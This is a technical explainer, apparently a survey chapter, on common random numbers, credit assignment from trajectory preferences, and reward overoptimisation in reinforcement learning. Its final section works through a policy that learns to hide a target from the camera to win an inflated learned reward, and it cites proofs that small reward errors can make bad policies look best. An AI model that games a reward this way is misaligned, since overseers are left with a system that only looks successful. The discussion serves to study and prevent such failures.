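In practice, the correlation depends on the system and the outcome. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained tax policies for a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income. Both versions used the same 22 random seeds, each of which fixed the randomness in training and simulation. Across three training objectives, the correlation between the paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When both versions vary equally, r matched runs are worth about r/(1 − ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. Each matched run was therefore worth about 3 independent runs at the lowest correlation and more than 100 at the highest.

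In one comparison, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and from −0.097 to +0.018 when Sharma treated the same 44 runs as independent. If the paired outcomes were negatively correlated, pairing would give a less precise estimate than independent runs.

Sharma's calculation estimates the benefit of common random numbers from the matched runs alone. Matching does not change the distribution of either return alone, so these runs are enough to estimate both variances and the covariance. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), however, repeats the textbook advice that the only way to measure the benefit is to run the simulation again without common random numbers.

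The idea has a long history in control. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) showed how to convert any decision problem with random transitions into an equivalent one in which the current state and action fully determine the next state. In effect, the simulator draws its random numbers in advance and uses the same ones for every policy. The paper applied the method to a small test problem and to learning to ride a bicycle. The "vine" estimator in trust region policy optimization (TRPO; Schulman et al., 2015) uses common random numbers to compare single actions, trying several from the same state and comparing the results.

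### Clearer comparisons can still produce noisier updates

A training algorithm turns comparisons into changes to the policy, and these changes can become noisier even when the comparisons become clearer. Sakib analyses this problem for methods that run the same task G times and compare each reward with the group's average. The update is

g = (1/G) Σ_i (R_i − R̄) S_i

where R_i is the reward of rollout i, R̄ is the group average, and S_i is the direction in parameter space that makes the actions of rollout i more likely. In the *independent* design, every rollout gets its own random events. In the *paired* design, all G rollouts share one schedule of events, while the policy still samples its actions independently. Each new group gets a new schedule.

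Sakib first proves that pairing does not bias the update if the algorithm compares each rollout's reward, R_i, with the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. That average is a baseline that does not depend on the rollout's own actions, even though pairing exposes it to the same random conditions as R_i.

His second result is that the difference between two rewards has variance 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol) in the independent design and 2σ²_pol in the paired one. Pairing therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − λ, where λ is the luck share. In the worked example, this reduces the variance 26-fold. At the luck shares Sakib measured in his own agent, between 0.33 and 0.53, one paired comparison is worth only 1.5 to 2.1 independent ones.

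Neither result guarantees a less noisy update. For one type of noise, Sakib derives the exact condition. Suppose that the only noise comes from a grader that marks a true success as a failure with probability q. With pairing, the grader makes this error for every success in a group or for none. Let r_i be 1 for a true success and 0 for a true failure, S̄ the average of the S_i, and g_c the update computed from the true outcomes. Pairing lowers the total variance of the update exactly when

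E‖g_c‖² < (1/G²) · E[ Σ_i r_i ‖S_i − S̄‖² ]

The left side measures the size of the error-free update, and the right side measures how far the directions of the successful rollouts lie from the group average. When all rollouts in a group succeed, the left side is zero and pairing cannot do harm. Independent grading errors would create false differences in such a group, and the algorithm would then discourage some correct rollouts and encourage others. With q at 10 percent, this happens in 57 percent of all-correct groups of eight.

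Pairing makes the update noisier in Sakib's counterexample. A policy chooses with equal probability between two actions, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. With groups of eight and q at 10 percent, pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two rewards by 9 percent, from 0.495 to 0.450, but more than doubles the variance of the update, from 0.0026 to 0.0058. All successful rollouts took the same action, so they all push the policy in the same direction. A shared error removes all of these pushes at once, while independent errors usually remove only a few.

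### Does pairing help a policy learn?

Sakib then trained his back-office agent, a 2-billion-parameter language model, under both designs. Each run had 100 training steps, with 24 tasks per step and 8 rollouts per task. He tested two kinds of noise separately: the same tool faults as in his luck-share measurements, and a grader that rejected 10 percent of correct results. For each kind of noise, he trained three paired and three independent policies.

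Sakib registered his success criterion after one pilot run and before the other runs. The area under the learning curve, which is the average success rate over the course of training, had to be at least 0.03 higher with pairing, and the difference had to be positive for every seed. Pairing missed the criterion under both kinds of noise:

| Measure | Paired | Independent | Difference for each seed |
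|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults, learning curve | 0.629 | 0.592 | +0.054, −0.002, +0.059 |
| Tool faults, final success | 66.8% | 61.8% | +4.0, +1.0, +10.2 points |
| Grader errors, learning curve | 0.864 | 0.862 | +0.001, +0.020, −0.013 |
| Grader errors, final success | 89.4% | 88.0% | +0.3, +2.7, +1.2 points |

Under tool faults, pairing raised final success by 5.1 points on average, and all three seeds improved. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because three seeds are few and the 95 percent interval for the learning-curve difference (−0.004 to +0.078) includes zero. Under grader errors, any benefit was too small to detect. Repeating one paired run on different hardware changed its learning-curve score by 0.05, far more than the average difference between the two designs.

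Measurements of the updates themselves were more favourable to pairing. At eight checkpoints from two training runs, pairing reduced the variance of the update by 21 to 30 percent under grader errors and by 40 to 63 percent under tool faults. However, six of these checkpoints came from the paired run whose learning curve was slightly worse than its independent counterpart's, so the less noisy updates there did not make the policy learn faster.

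One possible reason is that rollouts sharing a fault can all receive the same reward, in which case the group produces no update. Under tool faults, all eight rollouts received the same reward in 52 to 54 percent of paired groups, compared with about 13 percent of independent groups. Sakib could not determine whether the lost reward differences would have been useful for training the policy.

In Leduc, a small two-player poker game, less noisy comparisons also did not consistently produce better policies. *OSCC* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) compared different actions from the same position, using the same hidden cards and the same later chance events. Across 100,000 comparisons, sharing this randomness reduced the variance of the difference in return by 56 percent. In one learning test, policies trained with independent randomness were slightly harder to exploit at the end of training on all three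 seeds. In a separate test with five seeds, policies trained with shared randomness earned higher returns.

Hu and colleagues also found that the way of sharing randomness that gave the least noisy comparisons did not give the least noisy updates. With three possible actions, sharing both the cards and the later events gave the lowest comparison variance, 18.2, and an update noise of 0.092. Sharing only the later events raised the comparison variance to 25.3 but lowered the update noise to 0.078.

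Both studies trained policies on numerical rewards. Fitting a preference model to verdicts on matched rollouts would add a step between the comparison and the policy update, and neither study measured the effect of that step.

### When a baseline misleads ordinary regression

If numerical returns are available, a developer can also fit a reward model to them directly. Whether pairs from the same starting situation improve on this depends on what the model can represent. Suppose the arm has mostly used quick pushes when the block was near and careful pushes when it was far away:

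| Start | Quick push | Careful push |
|---|---|---|
| Block near | 9 runs, return 12 | 1 run, return 13 |
| Block far | 1 run, return 3 | 9 runs, return 4 |

The careful push is better by 1 point from either start. But a model given only the type of push will learn the average returns, 11.1 for quick pushes and 4.9 for careful ones, and rank the quick push higher. Training on differences between pushes from the same start gives the correct ranking, because the effect of the start cancels.

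Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study this situation in general. They write the reward for action a in context x as

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

where the model can represent f but may be unable to represent the baseline b. *Value regression* fits the model to each observed reward. *Value difference regression* fits f(x, a) − f(x, a′) to the difference between two rewards from the same context, which removes b(x) whatever its form.

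When the learner chooses from a finite set of candidate functions, the error bound for value regression includes a term for the part of the reward that none of them can represent. More data doesn't shrink this term, and the bound for difference regression doesn't include it. Lee and colleagues also construct a problem in which value regression chooses badly with high probability no matter how many contexts it sees, while the probability that difference regression chooses the best action approaches one exponentially fast.

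Lee and colleagues did not find that differences worked better in every case. If the model can represent the baseline, absolute rewards contain useful information that differences discard. In one simulation, the recorded policy rarely took actions of different quality in the same context, so few pairs were informative. Without a misleading baseline, value regression did better in every tested instance that had any informative pairs. As the baseline increased, difference regression overtook value regression.

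They also tested both methods on choosing between language-model responses, using 800 training prompts with 2 to 512 scored responses each. With 64 or more responses per prompt, difference regression chose better responses under all three reward models that supplied the scores. With 512, it reduced the average loss from choosing a suboptimal response by 10 to 24 percent.

A baseline cancels from the Bradley-Terry loss in the same way when both rollouts have the same start, but it may not cancel when their starts differ.

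### Starting from the same state is not enough

A simulator that can save and restore its state lets researchers start several continuations from exactly the same point. *MA-WAM* (2026) tests a planner that controls several agents at once in this way. The researchers fix one simulator state, generate several candidate action sequences and execute all of them to see whether the planner's model picked the best. Running every candidate takes more computation than checking the model against recorded snippets.

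Continuations from the same state can still differ because of later random events. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) tested a method that repeatedly copies a game's state, plays seven continuations of 20 steps each with an unchanged policy, and resumes the game from the end of the best one. This raised the return by 12.8 percent in Craftax, a survival game. However, all seven continuations began with the same action at 84.9 percent of decision points, and most of the gain came from keeping lucky outcomes.

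The method of Admoni and colleagues can benefit from that luck because the game continues from the chosen outcome. A policy trained to imitate the winning continuations could not reproduce that luck. When the researchers made the continuations share their random events, the gap between the best and the average continuation shrank substantially. Matched pairs for training therefore need the same later random events as well as the same starting state.

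Another option is to compare decisions instead of outcomes. *AVERT-VLN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions through a building, such as "pass through the arch beside the bed". A separate vision-language model monitors the robot for signs that it is lost. When it detects them, the software returns to the last point the monitor rated as on track and pairs the robot's original decision there with one based on a human correction. Both decisions share the same instruction, visual history and current image, and a version of DPO trains the robot to prefer the corrected one.

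On a benchmark of unfamiliar buildings, the robot's success rate without human help rose from 52.9 to 55.0 percent, though it followed the reference routes slightly less closely. To control for the extra data, Liu and colleagues also ran additional supervised training, which reached 53.4 percent. They don't report how much these figures vary between training runs, and they did not train on pairs from different situations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from matching. The experiment does show that developers can build same-state pairs without replaying any random events, provided that someone can say what the better decision would have been.

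### The limits of matching

Nobody can replay all the random events that affect a physical robot. An operator can put the block back on a mark and dry the table, but cannot reproduce camera noise or the way the block catches on a scratch. Matching some of the conditions still helps. If the block's starting position accounts for 16 of the 25 units of episode variance in the worked example, resetting it reduces the variance of the difference from 52 to 20. The better policy then wins 59 percent of the time, and the test needs about 250 comparisons instead of 640.

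Even in a simulator, the two rollouts diverge after the first different action. Suppose policy A touches the block at step 10 and policy B at step 14, and each contact draws one random number to set the friction. If both simulators read their random numbers in order, A's extra draw shifts every later number, and the two runs no longer share events. Sakib therefore ties each random draw to a description of the event, such as the second attempt to read a particular customer record. Hu and colleagues do the same with the chance events in poker.

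This keeps the events aligned, but the same event can still affect the two rollouts differently. A bump that ruins A's push may miss B's block because the block is already somewhere else. Such differences can accumulate in longer rollouts and reduce the covariance. *DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) uses short rollouts with common random numbers to test small changes to how simulated robot teams process sensor data. In tests with severely mismatched sensors, the shared randomness appeared important to the method's gains in mapping.

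Matching also reduces the variety of conditions in the training data. With a budget of 240 rollouts, groups of eight cover 30 different episodes instead of 240. This matters especially for estimating a policy's average return. By Sakib's formula, G rollouts in one episode are worth

G / (1 + (G − 1)λ)

rollouts in separate episodes. With the worked example's luck share of 0.96, eight rollouts in one episode are worth 1.03. They provide excellent comparisons with each other but almost no information about how the policy does in general. Sakib looked for harm from the reduced variety by testing his agents on two types of fault that they had not met in training. The paired agents did 2.3 points better on average, with a 90 percent interval from −0.4 to +5.2, so pairing did no detectable damage there.

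### What to do when the luck cannot be replayed

The simplest alternative is to run each policy many times and compare averages. In the worked example, averaging k runs of each policy in separate episodes reduces the variance of the difference to 52/k. Reaching the precision of a single matched pair therefore takes 26 runs of each policy, or 52 rollouts instead of 2. For a robot arm that takes a minute per attempt, each such comparison would take most of an hour. But the average covers 52 different episodes and requires no control over the random events.

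A less demanding approach is to estimate each rollout's return from its starting conditions, subtract that baseline from the actual return, and compare the remainders. If the estimate explains 90 percent of the episode variance, the variance of the difference between rollouts falls from 52 to 7, and the test requires about 90 comparisons. This approach requires numerical returns and enough data to fit the estimate. The estimate must also exclude anything the policy influenced, such as the block's position halfway through the episode.

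An estimate from the starting conditions also cannot account for a bump that comes later. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a *counterfactual world model*, which takes a recorded run and predicts what would have happened under the same random events if the policy had acted differently. The predicted returns are the baseline for the recorded one. In one version, the researchers train an ordinary image-generating world model on recordings that need not be matched. To change an action afterwards, they work out which internal noise would have produced the observed frame, then generate the frame again with the same noise and a different action.

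Kim and colleagues tested the method on the browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. They trained each type of policy fifteen times, with three alternative continuations for each recorded one:

| Source of the alternatives | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Game, new random events | 7.3 ± 14.2 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Game, same random events | 3.3 ± 0.4 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
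| Ordinary world model | 7.9 ± 14.1 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| Counterfactual world model | 3.8 ± 1.2 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

The policies trained with the counterfactual model did almost as well as those trained by replaying the real game. Collisions varied widely across the training runs that used new random events, which suggests that a few of those runs failed badly. Sharing the events may therefore have helped mainly by making training more reliable.

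Errors in the model's predicted returns can bias the update, whereas replaying the real events does not. The proof that the method makes the update less noisy also requires luck to vary more than the interaction between luck and actions. With three alternatives per recorded run, the standard deviation of the luck must be at least 3.8 times that of the interaction. For the pushing arm, with an episode effect of 5 points, the benefit of a given push could vary by no more than about 1.3 points between episodes. The dinosaur game suits the method because the obstacles appear regardless of what the player does. A robot arm is a harder case because the same wet patch may affect a firm push and a gentle one quite differently.

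## How does one verdict on a whole trajectory become credit for single actions?

Matching the conditions removes luck from a comparison, but the comparison still gives only one verdict on two whole runs. A policy chooses its actions one at a time, so a learning algorithm has to work out which actions in the better run to repeat. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

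### Equal totals, different guidance

Suppose run A of the pushing arm puts the block on the target in five steps, although a hard push at step 3 knocks the block sideways. Run B stops short of the target. Three reward models might score the steps of run A like this (the numbers are invented):

| Step of run A | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moves to the block | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
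| 2. Pushes it halfway | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3. Pushes too hard, block veers off | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 4. Goes round the block | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5. Pushes it onto the target | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If each model also gives run B a total of 1.2, all three predict with probability 0.69 that a judge will prefer run A, so they have the same loss. If their totals also agree on the held-out runs, they have the same pairwise accuracy. But Model 1 penalises the hard push, Model 2 scores it like any other step, and Model 3 gives it three times the combined reward of the other four steps.

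The comparisons cover only recorded runs, so the three models' totals can agree on all of those and still differ on other runs. A policy trained on Model 3 might learn to hit the block hard, fetch it back and hit it again, earning 1.5 each time. If the data contain no such run, no verdict contradicts the model. If the totals agreed on every run the arm could make, every policy would have the same expected return under all three models, and the differences between the models would affect only how quickly a policy learned.

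Adding a constant to the reward at every step causes a related problem. A constant of 0.5 raises both five-step totals by 2.5 and leaves the predicted preference at 0.69. But if the episode ends when the block reaches the target, an arm that finishes in five steps gains 2.5 from the change, while one that takes fifty steps gains 25. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a maze with a reward of −1 per step. Changing the reward to +1 does not alter any preference between segments of equal length, but the best policy now avoids the exit. The common practice of making all episodes equally long prevents this error.

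### Treating every step of the winner as better

Some methods turn a verdict into step-by-step labels by assuming that it holds at every step. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, do this to fine-tune diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Their method begins with a version of DPO that compares two actions from the same state. Since collecting a verdict for every action would take too much work, they extend it to whole trajectories. They assume that each state-action pair in the preferred trajectory is "likely superior" to the pair at the same time step in the other. In simplified notation, the loss for two trajectories of T steps is

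L = −Σ_t log σ(m_t)

where the margin m_t measures how much more the training has raised the probability of the preferred run's action at step t than that of the other run's action.

Now suppose run B makes a careful push at step 3 but knocks the block off the table at step 5. The judge rightly prefers run A, but the loss still raises the probability of run A's hard push at step 3 and lowers that of run B's careful one.

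The per-step loss reinforces the mistake more than the good actions. Suppose other pairs have taught the policy to avoid hard pushes, so the margin m_t is −1 at step 3 and 2 at each of the other four steps. The size of the update at each step is proportional to σ(−m_t), which is 0.73 at step 3 and 0.12 elsewhere, so the mistake gets six times as much reinforcement as each of the good actions. A loss on the summed margin, which is 7, would apply a factor of only 0.0009 to every step. It would barely reinforce the mistake, because the policy already ranks the two runs correctly as wholes.

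The extension also violates DPO's requirement of a shared starting state, because the two runs are usually in different states once their actions differ.

Over many pairs, these errors can cancel. If runs with a hard push usually lose, the updates against hard pushes outnumber those in favour. But suppose a skilled controller pushes hard and recovers, while a clumsy one pushes gently and fails for other reasons. Most hard pushes then occur in winning runs, and the errors do not cancel. Vatsa and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on long manipulation tasks, even when 30 percent of the verdicts are corrupted. Corrupted verdicts are a different problem, though, because in this example the verdict is correct and only the inference about step 3 is wrong.

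### An accurate ranking that did not help the policy

*Event2Reward* measured both the accuracy of trajectory comparisons and the performance of policies trained afterwards. The researchers started with a vision-language model that estimates task progress from camera images on a scale from 0 to 1. It had learned from successful runs, with labels that rise steadily over time. The researchers then trained it further in several ways.

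One version also learned from trajectory preferences. A separate output of the network, the preference head, received eight frames from each of two runs, along with start and goal images, and learned to pick the successful run. Another version learned from *progress relations* within a single run. If a mug slips from the gripper, the task is clearly less complete than before the drop, even though it is hard to say how complete it is. Both versions used the same 2,559 additional rollouts.

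The preference head identified the successful run in 95.0 percent of held-out success-failure pairs, averaged over ten tasks, and in 98.3 percent on the four tasks that the researchers used for reinforcement learning. It was more accurate when the successful run came second (99.3 percent) than when it came first (92.6 percent). These percentages imply that it picked the second run in both orders for about 30 of the 433 pairs.

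Each model then supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. A policy learned small corrections to a fixed base policy over 1.2 million steps, with five random seeds per task. With p_t for the predicted progress at step t and γ for the discount factor, the reward was

r_t = task reward + γ p_{t+1} − p_t

The main measure was the normalised area under the learning curve (AUC), which is the average success rate over the course of training. The results, with standard deviations across seeds, were:

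| Training of the progress model | Mean AUC | Success at last test |
|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 14.9 ± 8.1% | 27.1 ± 24.4% |
| Time labels | 19.6 ± 10.1% | 46.1 ± 15.2% |
| Time labels and trajectory preferences | 19.4 ± 14.3% | 46.9 ± 30.5% |
| Time labels and progress relations | 36.7 ± 7.8% | 74.7 ± 14.2% |
| Progress relations only | 8.3 ± 7.9% | 17.9 ± 14.6% |

Adding preferences did not detectably improve the average result, although the wide variation between seeds could hide a moderate effect in either direction. On one task, the preference head ranked all 20 held-out pairs correctly, but the policy's AUC was only 6.0 percent. It was 5.5 percent without preference training and 19.8 percent with progress relations. The gain from relations did not come simply from the changed mixture of training clips. With the same mixture but without the relation loss, the AUC was 19.1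 percent.

The researchers' explanation is that the preference head does the ranking, while the reward comes from the progress head. Preference training changes the network that both heads share, but this does not guarantee that the progress head will give useful rewards at each step. The researchers also tested the progress head on runs in which the robot permanently lost some of its progress. When trained with time labels alone, it predicted lower progress after the loss in 41.6 percent of comparisons. This rose to 48.6 percent with added preferences and 54.5 percent with added relations. Training with relations only gave the highest figure, 58.9 percent, but the predictions within a run varied by just 0.002 on average, so the rewards were too small to guide the policy.

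The reward formula shows why comparing totals could not have revealed the difference between these models. The researchers set predicted progress to zero at the end of an episode. Over T steps, the discounted progress terms cancel except for the first and last:

Σ_t γ^t (γ p_{t+1} − p_t) = γ^T p_T − p_0 = −p_0

The progress model therefore adds the same amount to every run from a given start, whatever the robot does. Apart from chance, the differences between the trained models in the table must come from when the rewards arrive within a run.

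This experiment does not test the standard Bradley-Terry reward model, which ranks trajectories by summing the same step rewards that train the policy. That model avoids the mismatch between heads but still has the ambiguity of the five-step example. Progress relations add information that reduces this ambiguity, and they can be quick to collect. In the real-robot tests, marking the events in five imperfect runs took about one minute per task.

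### Sharing credit across a segment or a stage

Another remedy is to avoid single-step scores altogether. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, fit an advantage function, which estimates how an action compares with the best one available, to comparisons of 64-step segments. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, each with the weight

w = exp(A(τ) / λ)

where A(τ) is the summed advantage of the segment τ, and λ controls how strongly the method favours the best segments. All 64 actions in a segment receive the same weight.

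They compared this with weighting each action by its own estimated advantage. Across ten simulated manipulation tasks, the success rates were:

| Comparisons | Imitation without weights | One weight per action | One weight per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 40–44% | 51–52% |
| 500 | 57% | 63–67% | 78% |

The ranges cover two network designs. With 50 comparisons, single-action weights did worse than ignoring the comparisons.

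Whether shorter segments give more precise credit depends on what the judges compared. Taranovic and colleagues kept an advantage function trained on 64-step segments and updated the policy with shorter pieces. Success fell from 78.2 percent with 64 steps to 75.8 percent with 32, 69.9 percent with 16 and 64.3 percent with 8. The verdicts constrain the summed advantage over 64 steps but leave the sum over any 8 of them much less certain. In another experiment, they also shortened the segments in the comparisons. Single-action weights then worked as well as segment weights at a length of one step, where the two methods are identical, and became much worse as segments grew to about 16 steps. People can rarely judge one step of a robot's movement, so one-step comparisons are mostly limited to simulated judges.

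The recorded data suited segment weights because they came from four policies of different skill, so the actions within a segment tended to be similarly good. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective when a segment mixes good and bad actions. In run A, the method would imitate the hard push as strongly as the final successful one.

*STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) divides runs at meaningful events instead of after a fixed number of steps. Its rules separate reaching, grasping, transporting and placing by detecting when the gripper touches an object, lifts it or brings it close to the goal. A DPO-style loss then compares the same stage in two runs if the robot has completed the previous stage. The loss also includes a penalty for each stage, such as the average distance between gripper and object while reaching.

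The fairest comparison is with GRAPE, an earlier method that applies a similar loss to whole trajectories. The success rates for two robot models on two sets of simulated tasks were:

| Robot model and tasks | Imitation only | Whole trajectories (GRAPE) | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7% | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0% | 18.0% | 20.8% |
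| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6% | 22.6% | 27.7% |

For π0.5, training on whole-trajectory preferences gave worse results than imitation alone on both sets of tasks. Stages helped most in stacking a green block on a yellow one, where success with OpenVLA rose from 22.7 percent under GRAPE to 43.7 percent. The much higher headline results of Xu and colleagues, 98.0 and 96.4 percent, come from training that also includes online reinforcement learning.

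Stages narrow the credit problem but do not remove it. In the published algorithm, each stage keeps the label of the run it came from, so a clumsy grasp in the winning run still counts as the better grasp. The stage cost depends only on the recorded movement, so it changes how strongly a pair affects the policy but not the direction of the update. The rules also use object positions, which GRAPE's success and failure labels do not contain, so better credit assignment may not explain the whole gain.

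### Do people judge the outcome or the decision?

How credit should flow to actions also depends on what the judge was comparing. Let V\*(s) be the return that the best policy would expect from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a there and following the best policy afterwards. If the action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the change in prospects splits into two parts:

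r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s) = [ r + V\*(s′) − Q\*(s, a) ] − [ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ]

The left side measures the outcome. The first bracket is luck, and the second is regret.

Suppose the arm's expected return is 10 if it pushes carefully and 7 if it pushes hard. The careful push hits a scratch in the table, and the expected return afterward is 6, while the hard push happens to go well and the expected return afterward is 9. A judge of outcomes prefers the hard push, because 9 is only 1 below the initial 10, while 6 is 4 below it. The careful push is better to a judge of decisions, because its regret is 0 and the hard push's is 3.

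*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* found that regret described people's choices better than summed reward did. However, the delivery task the people judged had no random events, so the luck term was always zero, and judging outcomes gave the same ranking as judging decisions. The study therefore suggests that people consider a segment's prospects as well as its rewards, but it is not evidence that they disregard good or bad luck.

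The difference matters because any number of perfectly reliable outcome judgements can fail to identify the best action. In one of that paper's proofs, a safe action always gives a reward of 0, while a risky action gives either w or −10 with equal probability. A judge of outcomes ranks w above 0 and 0 above −10, whether w is 9 or 11. But the risky action's average reward is −0.5 if w is 9 and +0.5 if w is 11. A judge of decisions would therefore rank both risky outcomes below the safe one if w is 9, and above it if w is 11.

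Developers may be able to influence whether people judge segments by regret or by summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways to do this: showing people each segment's calculated regret or summed reward, training them to apply one of the two standards, and changing the wording of the question. Showing the numbers and training people both brought choices close to the intended standard, but showing the numbers is impractical outside experiments because it requires the true reward function. Changing the question had significant effects only for some standards and settings. When people trained on one task moved to another, they no longer followed one of the standards, perhaps because of fatigue.

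Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people do judge decisions, the function a developer fits to their verdicts approximates the optimal advantage rather than a reward. The optimal advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is zero for the best action in each state and negative for all others, so a controller can choose the action with the highest advantage.

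Knox and colleagues also show that using the exact advantage as a reward does no harm. The highest reward in every state is zero, so the highest possible return is also zero, and only policies that take the best action at every step achieve it. A bad action is penalized immediately. But with an estimated advantage, the highest value in some states may be above zero. A sequence of actions that returns the robot to where it began can then have a positive total reward, which a policy can collect repeatedly, as in the cycle of hitting and fetching the block. They conclude that choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage is simpler and better than treating the estimate as a reward.

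Judging decisions removes luck from the verdict but does not divide the credit among the actions in a segment. The simulated judge in *PAWS* judged decisions by preferring segments whose actions a strong policy was likely to take, yet the advantage estimates for single actions were still poor guides.

### What theory guarantees

Totals can reveal the value of single steps if the recorded runs overlap in enough different ways. If two runs are identical except at step 3, any difference between their totals comes from that step. Many overlapping runs work like simultaneous equations in which the step values are the unknowns.

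*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* determines how many runs this takes when the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. Each run has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and its label is a number whose average equals the true total. The paper's algorithm fits step rewards to these labels and favours policies that do well even under pessimistic estimates of their value. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of runs sufficient to come within ε of the best policy's return is proportional to

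C · H⁴ / ε²

The coverage constant C compares how often the best policy takes each action in each state with how often the recorded policy did. If both policies reach some state equally often, but the best policy always makes a careful push there and the recorded policy made one only once in a hundred times, C is at least 100.

The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the growth with H and ε. When every step has its own reward label, the known lower bound grows only as H³, so replacing step labels with one label per run adds a factor of H. The proof uses a problem without random transitions, so the extra factor comes from compressing the rewards into one number.

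Pairwise verdicts give a guarantee with the same dependence on H and C, multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model. The guarantee requires that:

- the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true totals
- the reward model can represent the true step rewards
- the value model can represent the values that the algorithm computes, at least approximately
- the recordings cover the actions of the best policy

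The randomness in the Bradley-Terry formula splits the verdicts on close pairs, and how evenly they split shows the size of the difference. The outcome judge in the gambling example is perfectly reliable, so its verdicts show only which rollout is better.

The guarantee also requires the goal to be a sum of step rewards. If a run counts as a success only when every step succeeds, learning from outcomes can take exponentially many runs, even with good coverage and no random transitions. With 20 steps, the theorem requires at least 262,144 recorded runs to guarantee a success rate within one eighth of the best policy's. The pushing arm may not face this worst case because it can usually recover from a bad push, but a robot with one chance at each of twenty assembly steps is closer to it.

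## Why can a reward model that ranks held-out pairs well mislead the policy trained on it?

The guarantee for pairwise comparisons holds only if the recorded rollouts cover the actions of the best policy. Training also leads the policy towards any behaviour the reward model overrates, and the recorded rollouts may contain almost none of it. Statisticians call this difference between the recorded and new rollouts *distribution shift*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that good predictions on the data that produced the comparisons do not guarantee good behaviour on the optimised policy's outputs.

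### How a 1 percent error becomes the policy's destination

Suppose there are three kinds of recorded rollouts of the pushing arm, and the reward model scores two kinds without error. In the third kind, the arm hovers over the target and hides it from the camera, and the model wrongly scores this as an excellent result.

| Kind of rollout | Share of recordings | True return | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
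| Block stops short | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Block reaches the target | 49% | 10 | 10 |
| Arm hides the target | 1% | 0 | 12 |

The model correctly ranks 96 percent of the pairs whose true returns differ. In a test set of 400 random pairs, only about eight would compare a hiding run with another kind of run.

Now let a policy train on these scores with the KL penalty described earlier. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the initial probability of each rollout by exp(score/β), so a smaller β means harder optimisation. If training can change only how often each kind of rollout occurs, the results are:

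| β | Runs that hide the target | Predicted return | True return | Accuracy on the new policy's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 6.0 | 5.9 | 96% |
| 2 | 5% | 10.0 | 9.3 | 25% |
| 1 | 13% | 10.3 | 8.7 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 11.1 | 4.7 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 12.0 | 0.2 | 0% |

Mild optimisation improves the policy a great deal. With further optimisation, the predicted return keeps rising while the true return falls, a pattern known as *reward overoptimisation*. The model's accuracy on the old recordings stays at 96 percent throughout, because neither the recordings nor the model has changed.

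Accuracy on the new rollouts is also hard to interpret. At β = 2 it has already dropped to 25 percent, although the policy is much better than before. Training has removed most of the runs that stop short, which also removes most of the easy pairs. Of the remaining pairs with different true returns, about three quarters compare a successful run with a hiding run, and the reward model gets all of those wrong.

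### How small does the error have to be?

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues define a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward over the data, and a policy's regret as how far its return falls short of the best possible. If the data give every state-action pair a positive probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still make a bad policy look best.

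A simplified argument shows why both results hold. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let episodes last H steps, and let m be the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. An average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/m on any single pair, so the model misjudges the return of any policy by at most Hε/m. The policy that looks best to the model is then within

2Hε/m

of the true best. With 10,000 equally common pairs and 50 steps, guaranteeing a return within 5 points of the best requires an average error of no more than 0.000005.

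Suppose a bad policy visits only state-action pairs that make up less than a fraction ε of the data. A reward model can give those pairs the maximum reward and be exact everywhere else. Its average error is then below ε, but the bad policy has the highest possible predicted return. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

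*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also separates accuracy from coverage. Its bound on regret depends on the reward error on the labelled data and on a coverage factor. This factor becomes large, possibly without limit, when outputs that the trained policy is likely to produce are rare in those data. More labels of the same kind reduce the error but don't change the coverage factor.

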